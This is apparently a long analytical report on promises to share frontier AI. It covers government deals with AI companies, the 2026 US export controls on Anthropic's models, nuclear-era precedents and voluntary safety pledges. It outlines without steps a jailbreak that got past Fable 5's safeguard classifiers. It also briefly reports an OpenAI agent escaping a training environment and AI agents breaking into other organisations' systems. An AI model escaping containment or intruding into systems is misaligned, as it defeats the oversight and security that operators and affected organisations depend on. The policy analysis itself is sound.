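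| Discounted use | None | None for the government | None, apart from free security help | Not stated |
| Custom models | Possible "sovereign solutions" | None | A choice of more than 11,000 existing models | Models adapted to defence |
| Weights | None | None | Some models on the customer's own hardware | Presumably copies on French servers |
| Share of profits | None | None | None | None announced |
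| Say over updates | None | None | Not stated | Presumably, for the copies France runs |
| Protection from a shut-off | None | None | A lawsuit by Microsoft, and partners with back-up code | Presumably good, because France runs the system |

OpenAI has offered its own government better prices. In September 2026 it waived the licence fee for American federal, state, local and tribal governments, normally $15 per user per month, and halved their usage charges, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. It also offered the US government part of the company, according to Euronews' *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (2026). A rich ally can try to buy a share of the proceeds, which a country like Chile could hardly do. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that Gulf funds were discussing a financing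 round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

### How American export law reaches these deals

American export controls can restrict a foreign AI project's access to chips and model weights. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models in June 2026, it claimed that it could also control the mere use of a model.

The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic by private letter. The Harvard Law Review explains that the export regulations let the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence without writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls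 this an unprecedented use of the law. Lawyers have not settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June in a letter saying that a licence was "no longer required", which does not give up the power it had claimed (quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

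The order came ten weeks after Anthropic signed its memorandum with Australia. Anthropic had not promised continued service, so it did not break the memorandum. It could not have made such a promise reliably, because a government that had not signed the memorandum controlled whether the service continued.

Microsoft's promise is stronger but has gaps. It covers orders to suspend cloud operations, but might not cover an order against a single AI model. A lawsuit may also take too long, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows, and a hospital or tax office could not wait months for a ruling. The copies of its software in Switzerland would help, but American controls can apply to American software abroad, so Washington might forbid Microsoft's partners to use them.

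Storing data in Europe does not necessarily keep it from American officials either, because the Cloud Act lets the US government demand data from American providers wherever they store it. Microsoft has acknowledged that it "cannot guarantee" the sovereignty of French customers' data against such a demand, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*.

### Why governments accept

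Like the Trump administration, the companies argue that most countries cannot afford to build leading AI themselves. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said on a panel that "infrastructure is destiny" and that the programme would help countries determine their own future (Fortune, 2025). Data centres bring construction work, and OpenAI expects them to support new local companies.

OpenAI also presents its offer as a way to spread "democratic AI", by which it means that people can choose how they direct AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete freely. The UAE was an odd first partner, because its rulers are hereditary. OpenAI could reply that the UAE would have bought AI from somebody anyway, and that a Chinese supplier would have asked for fewer safeguards. But if the aim is to prevent governments from amassing control, what the contract forbids the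 UAE to do matters more than who supplies the chips.

Governments mostly want useful tools soon. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, gives the example of Consult, a program that uses an OpenAI model to sort the public's responses to government proposals. DSIT writes in *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* that Consult does in minutes what takes officials weeks, and leaves important decisions to experts. Australia hopes for investment as well as safety research. Rwanda has a three-year memorandum with Anthropic to support its plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth.

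A non-binding memorandum also leaves the government free to choose its suppliers. Britain did not promise to buy anything from OpenAI, and Australia reserved the right to work with other companies. British officials could already choose among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Redbox, a government tool for summarising and drafting documents, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*.

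### Dependence and what a buyer could demand

Critics expect governments to find it harder to leave a provider the longer they use it. One critic, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world*, compares OpenAI's approach to that of cloud companies, which spread by "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". A ministry that has trained its staff and rebuilt its procedures around one model will find it expensive to switch, even if its contract allows it. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises a political risk as well, that regulators who depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it.

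The June cut-off made allies' dependence on Washington harder to ignore. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that it increased Europe's desire for its own AI. Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting might not have solved the problem, because moving the weights to Europe would itself have been an export. Saran (2026) argues in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain cannot rely on allies and must do more to build everything from chips to applications.

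George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's programme for countries, said in December 2026 that governments, not Sam Altman, are in charge of AI ambitions (Cabral, 2026). Governments decide what to buy and where to use it, but not what OpenAI builds next. The choice of three suppliers in Redbox protects Britain only against relying on a single company. All three are American, so the US government could restrict them all.

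A buyer that wants real sovereignty needs a system that would keep running if the supplier and the supplier's government both withdrew. That would require a copy of the weights on hardware the buyer controls, the legal right to keep using them, and staff who could maintain the system. The buyer could also demand the right to test and refuse updates, and to keep an older version for a fixed period. The law firm CMS advises British public bodies to check limits on use and to plan for a supplier becoming unavailable. The limits matter because a supplier may prohibit something that a ministry considers essential, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic.

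A contract with a company cannot bind the US government. An allied government could ask for an American export licence or a treaty before it pays, but neither is permanent, so it would still need a fallback from outside the United States and would have to test it regularly. Mistral could provide one, although it would also be a foreign supplier to every country except France. France probably needs American chips to expand its system.

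Companies have good reasons to refuse the most important demand, which is for model weights, because handing them over carries the risks of theft and misuse that worried the drafters of the Diffusion Rule. The most a government can get may be full control of a somewhat weaker model and rented access to the best one. This is sensible while the two models are close in capability. If one company gained a decisive advantage, the government could keep public offices running on the weaker model but would not have much power to resist.

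A buyer's bargaining power depends on having other suppliers, and the UAE gave up some of that power by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China.

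## Who was allowed to use the strongest models in 2026

A promise to share AI is easy to keep until a model becomes dangerous or valuable enough to withhold. The strongest models reached that point in 2026, when they became better than nearly all people at breaking into computer systems. The companies and governments that had promised to share AI then had to decide who could use these models.

### The companies' lists of partners

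Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because hackers could have used it to find software flaws and attack critical networks. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use an early version, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries were given access. OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

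These programmes had a good security rationale. Defenders benefit from a head start because they have to fix every machine, while an attacker needs only one they missed. Outsiders also benefited, since a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But the companies alone chose the partners, and a government they left out had no right to join.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few Glasswing partners. Because both versions used the same underlying model, only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities.

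### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of these safeguards. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. The order made no exception for allies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

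Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available everywhere. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

The administration gave several reasons for the restriction. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the restriction to hardening the US government's national security systems, which could take a few weeks. Another official complained of Anthropic's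 "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the safeguards, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger. It understood the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which weaker models found the flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

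Outsiders largely agreed with Anthropic, which had billions of dollars at stake and so had a reason to play down the problem. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting the company's position. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models also posed.

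The government still had a reasonable case for acting. A minor jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail, and the next one might give users the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, but it had warned of this when it released Fable 5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release. If so, officials learned much less from Amazon's report than their severe response suggests.

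### What allies asked for

Britain had more reason than most countries to expect an exception. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and its government had signed agreements with American AI companies. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore access for British citizens and companies. A source close to Trump said the request had "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Another official called an exemption even for a G7 ally "completely illogical" (Awesome Capital, 2026, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, a copy of a New York Post report).

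The order would have barred foreigners but let Americans keep using both versions. That made sense if any foreign user might pass the model to a hostile state, but Americans can also sell access or misuse a model. An American criminal could have kept using it when a British hospital could not use it to check its software. Officials may have chosen this approach because they wanted to act quickly and export law, which deals with foreigners, was the tool they had.

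G7 leaders were meeting in France that week, and several delegations discussed wider access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The article cites a diplomatic source who said these partners could be countries or companies. If Washington trusted Britain as a country, British officials could decide which hospitals and banks needed the model, whereas they would have to ask about each one if Washington trusted companies individually.

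The order also undercut the administration's own offer to supply allies with American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the order showed that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" (quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese open models would become an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider.

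### How access came back

*US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that on 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick found that there were "appropriate safeguards" for a limited release of Mythos 5. The government approved a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. This makes sense if officials cared more about who would use each version than about how dangerous it was.

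On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request, although the company thought the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" and expected a broader release within weeks.

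The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Anthropic made no such promises to foreign governments, though it said it was working with the US government to bring Mythos 5 back to its international partners.

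| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who chose the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, including some abroad | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Open to customers worldwide |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The government barred foreigners; Anthropic shut out the rest |
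| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations | The government and Anthropic |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | OpenAI, with the government's approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again | Open to customers worldwide |
| 1 July | Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations | The government and Anthropic |

Anthropic's foreign partners lost a kind of access that American organisations recovered. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the administration criticised Europe for lacking a robust AI industry. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice. Their foreign customers face the same risk but cannot vote in congressional elections.

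### Whether the White House approves releases

In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of CNBC's report, describes a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which the government and companies would find and fix software flaws together. One source said the White House would also use it to decide who could have new models. Another said future releases to partners would need the government's explicit approval, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

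A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that testing was "voluntary" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless described a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

The denial is hard to reconcile with what officials had recently said. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Perhaps the White House meant that no law requires its approval, since Trump's order of 2 June asks companies to submit models voluntarily. But after what happened to Anthropic, any company that received such a request knew the Commerce Department could shut down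 its product within hours, so it might comply without being ordered to.

A formal refusal would give a foreign ally a decision to challenge and an official to hold responsible. If the government only makes suggestions, it can say that the company chose, and the company can say that it was following the government's wishes. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the same problem at home: "No law. No process. No oversight."

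### China's talks with its own companies

Chinese officials were also considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, says that they had held meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. They discussed both closed and more open models, including some that the companies had not yet released.

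Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. They had not decided whether to impose any limits or how broad they would be. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

Reuters found a possible model for the rules in an official journal of China's Supreme People's Court. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or within China. The proposal resembles the exception for "sensitive" technology in China's 2025 action plan, and its third level would cover the models that could give their owner a decisive advantage.

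On 17 July, nine days after the Reuters report, Xi praised open source in Shanghai and offered to help other countries develop AI. This did not necessarily contradict his officials, since China could publish many good models while keeping the best one at home. But developing countries would have had reason to ask which models his offer of equality included.

China has apparently not announced any limit since then. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's Commerce Ministry, which had led the July talks, protested that Chinese companies provided "safe and reliable services for global users", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It would be awkward for China to restrict foreign access soon after the ministry had presented it as a virtue, but the statement did not rule out restrictions.

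Chinese companies were also withholding weights without being told to. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but, for the usual commercial reason, has offered flagships such as Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, only as a service. Foreigners could use them, but Alibaba could end that access whenever it liked or Beijing required it, so its customers were in much the same position as Anthropic's.

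### Models that companies keep for themselves

Every developer has its newest model to itself while training and testing it, before outside customers can use it. Altman predicted that OpenAI would have AGI by the end of 2026, but he meant an internal system, so the company could reach AGI before anyone outside could use it. A model can also cause trouble before it has customers. In September, an OpenAI agent escaped from a training environment.

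Keeping a model internal could also enlarge a company's lead. The company could use the model to write code and run experiments, and so build the next model faster, while competitors and the public work with something weaker. A company that withheld every model for good safety reasons could therefore approach a decisive advantage without breaking any safety promise. But it would fall short of OpenAI's goal of giving everyone a personal AGI, and it would be doing what Zuckerberg called most dangerous.

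### Advantage or caution

On one reading, these decisions show what those who made them would do with a larger lead. The US government denied the model to an ally that had helped test it, then restored the most capable version only to American organisations. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models during the dispute. A government that treats its allies this way when it is perhaps six months ahead of China would have even less reason to share when it no longer needed them.

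The decisions can also be read as responses to a specific danger. The order covered two models that had been available for three days, and the government lifted it once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. Foreigners then got Fable 5 back on the same terms as Americans. The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol also shut out nearly all American companies, and a government that only wanted to keep foreigners behind would not have wanted that. China's talks were partly a response to danger too, since officials feared that Washington might use Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software, though that fear is a better reason to repair the software than to keep Chinese models from Brazil or Kenya.

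The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration complicates both readings. Officials said the quarrel had nothing to do with the order, but Hegseth publicly cited the episode as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. If officials were partly punishing Anthropic, the order is weaker evidence of how they would treat allies in general. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that punishment was not the only reason for the order.

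A piece of evidence E can separate the two readings only to the extent that one makes it more likely than the other:

new odds of advantage over caution = old odds × P(E | advantage) / P(E | caution)

How long allies have to wait for access is better evidence of whether the government wanted an advantage than its first refusal to exempt Britain. A government that wanted an advantage would almost certainly have refused, but a cautious one might well have refused too, because it would have needed time to work out which users to trust. If, for illustration, the probabilities of refusal were 0.9 and 0.6, the refusal would multiply the odds that the government wanted an advantage by only 1.5. Now suppose that a year later American organisations had Mythos 5 and equally secure allied ones still did not. If the probabilities of that were, say, 0.8 and 0.1, it would multiply the odds by 8.

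The conditions for access would also help show a government's motive. A government worried about hacking could publish a security standard and admit any Canadian or Japanese bank that met it. One that wanted an advantage would be more likely to keep nationality as the test, or to change the standard whenever foreigners met it. Similarly, a Chinese limit on models with dangerous abilities would suggest caution, while a limit on whichever model was best would suggest a wish to stay ahead.

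Another test is whether either government withholds a model that is valuable but not especially dangerous, such as one that excels at designing factories. Giving that model only to domestic companies would be hard to explain as caution. Restricting a model that excels at hacking is a poor test because the same skill creates both the danger and the advantage.

For companies, the best evidence is whether they stop using a model themselves when they decide it is too dangerous for others. OpenAI's pause in September counts in its favour, because the company said it had stopped its own work on its most capable models. A company that withheld a model from the public but kept using it for AI research would benefit from withholding it, and outsiders could not detect this unless someone independent could inspect how the company was using the model.

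## How earlier promises were kept

The access decisions of 2026 are too recent to show how long anyone will keep a promise about AI, but two other sets of promises have longer records. Between 1943 and 1958 the United States promised to share its atomic knowledge with Britain, stopped sharing it, and then started again. AI companies have been making formal pledges to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked some of those pledges to see whether the companies kept them.

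### Roosevelt's promises to Britain

British scientists concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the United States to start a full programme. The American project soon outgrew the British one, and its managers began withholding information from the British. Churchill protested, and in August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed a secret agreement at Quebec. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent, and that scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully. Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

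Britain thus gained access to much of the research and a veto over the use of the bomb, but hardly any claim on the proceeds. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. They agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

Roosevelt told almost nobody about the Hyde Park document before he died the following April. The American copy had ended up among a naval aide's papers, apparently because the project's British code name, Tube Alloys, sounded like ship's equipment. When British officials mentioned the document, the Americans had to ask them for a copy.

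President Truman kept part of the bargain. In July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan, and that November Truman signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. But when the British asked for help building their own atomic plants, he replied that he had never agreed to that. On 1 August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act. The act, which made no exception for Britain, tightly restricted weapons information and barred exchanges of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that enforceable international safeguards existed.

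Secrecy was a large part of the reason. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, and McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that the act would not have existed if they had known about it. Legislators were also unwilling to share secrets because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and police arrested a British physicist soon afterwards.

But Truman knew about the Quebec Agreement, so secrecy cannot explain why he signed the act. He may have thought that a private wartime understanding could not bind Congress, and legally he was right, but he could still have told Congress what Roosevelt had promised. Roosevelt seems to have been sincere. His promise failed mainly because Truman did not feel bound by it and Congress did not know it existed.

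Britain's secret veto did not last long either. Senior members of Congress learned of it in 1947 and were furious that a foreign government had a say over American weapons. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the United States take the whole supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, in return for a limited exchange of information.

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October, and President Eisenhower asked Congress to relax the law. Congress did so in 1958, and the American and British governments signed a defence agreement that is still in force. Under the amended law, an ally could receive information on weapon design only if it had already made substantial progress by itself. Britain was the only ally that qualified, so it began receiving American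 help again after it had developed its own weapons and needed the help less.

### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was debating the McMahon Act, the United States also offered to give up its monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, had asked a group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. They published the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946.

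The consultants did not think inspectors could police rival governments' plants, because the same plant could make material for power stations or for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own or control the world's uranium and to run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do safer work under licence. If a government opened its own uranium mine or enrichment plant, that alone would show it was breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A country that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a decisive advantage, because its rivals could respond using the plants on theirs.

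Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

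Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, then trusted the Americans to give them up, which is a nearly pure case of the commitment problem. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed and trusted a closed society not to build bombs in secret. The Soviet Union also had reason to insist on a veto, because it expected to lose most votes in any international body of the time. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, which can't have reassured the Soviet Union.

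The plan failed more because of mistrust than bad faith, but better terms might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to accept any arrangement that left him without one. That also makes the offer weak evidence of American generosity, because a country risks little by offering something its rival is almost certain to refuse. Any plan for an international AI project, such as Hassabis's "CERN for AGI", would also have to settle who gives up what first.

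### How far the atomic case applies to AI

The US government owned the bomb, so one act of Congress could end the sharing. Private companies own the leading AI models and make money by selling access to them, so they have a reason to share that no weapons laboratory had. AI is also useful in almost every kind of work, while the bomb had a single purpose. In these respects, a promise to share AI should be easier to keep than one to share the bomb, at least if the promise is to give access.

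AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology, because model weights are easy to copy, whereas uranium was scarce and the plants that processed it were enormous. The nearest equivalent to those plants in AI is the large data centre, which is also hard to hide.

The most important difference is how long the lead might last. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and having them did not slow Soviet physicists, who tested their own in 1949. Britain also caught up enough by 1958 to have something to bargain with. If AI speeds up AI research, a country shut out of the best models might fall further behind each year and never reach that position. The promises to Britain failed even though the American lead was neither decisive nor permanent, which is a discouraging precedent for promises about a larger lead.

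But the most important restraint, the decision not to wage a preventive war during the monopoly, didn't depend on any agreement.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to:

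- test their systems for dangers before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights against theft
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- enable users to tell when content is AI-generated
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do
- research the risks of AI to society
- develop AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as cancer and climate change

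Only the last pledge is about what the companies would do with their success, and it is too vague to oblige a winner to share anything in particular. The others are mostly about safety, but they are still a useful test of how these companies treat promises to a government that cannot legally enforce them.

Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the wording of the eight pledges into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company received one point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. The researchers counted only documents they had found by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

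Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 75.6 percent. Some of that was luck, since about half of the final scores were points. If both gave points at roughly the final average rate, they would have agreed about 50 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

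This is only moderate agreement, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to the pledges' vague wording. Even people who had studied the text closely often disagreed about whether a company had kept its pledges.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. The first group had only two more months to comply, so the researchers suspect that it scored higher because the pledges fitted its existing business better.

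Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent in the study's summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The gap is exactly what would result if Palantir, a data analysis company, had scored zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point. This pledge matters most for a decisive advantage, because a company that can't protect its weights can't control who else gets them. But companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their security, and some that scored zero barely develop models of their own.

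The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws scored 34.4 percent, and the promises to test for safety and to work on society's greatest challenges each scored about 35 percent. Anthropic got no points for the promise on society's challenges, even though Amodei had published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described his hopes of curing diseases, a few months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

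Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2 percent. Many earned those points without doing anything, because they made no systems that produce sound or images. The eight that made such systems still averaged 83.9 percent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is unsurprising because companies describe their products to attract customers. The study could not establish what any company would have done without the pledges.

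The scores therefore measure public evidence, and the true record could be better or worse. A company may have protected its model weights in secret. It could also earn a point and still act against the spirit of the pledge, because the researchers credited constructive steps even when other conduct contradicted them. The pledges outlasted the administration that obtained them because nobody formally cancelled them.

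### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American laboratories, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China, and four more companies joined later. Their main promise was to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

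In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had such a policy. Musk's xAI published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. The result is mixed, but fairly good for a promise without penalties. Outsiders could check whether companies had kept the promise just by looking for the documents.

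The harder promise was to follow the frameworks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual report on its safety tests, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. Each company also writes its own thresholds and can revise them, so it can keep its promise to have a framework while changing what the framework requires. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a threshold has ever stopped a company from building a model it wanted to build.

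### The White House accord of September 2026

After AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, Trump invited technology executives to lunch on 29 September 2026. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended, but neither company signed.

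The accord is less than 400 words long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

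Companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). For example, five of the six signatories had promised outside testing in the 2023 pledges. The board's role and the coverage of training are more useful additions, and the latter extends the controls to models that a company keeps for itself. The auditor would check whether the controls work, but not whether the company was using a secret model to pull ahead of everyone else. None of the four layers requires a company to share access, proceeds or decisions with anyone.

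The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings. Outsiders have little chance of discovering a breach when the company pays the evaluator and only its board sees the report, and a moral obligation has little force if nobody knows it was broken.

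Among the signatories, Amodei called the accord "a start", while Musk joked that the companies were "grading each other's homework", according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, but added that companies cannot simply brush aside voluntary codes, especially when demands for regulation are growing. The accord may weaken those demands, however. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord a stopgap for it. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense to write the steps into law "over time".

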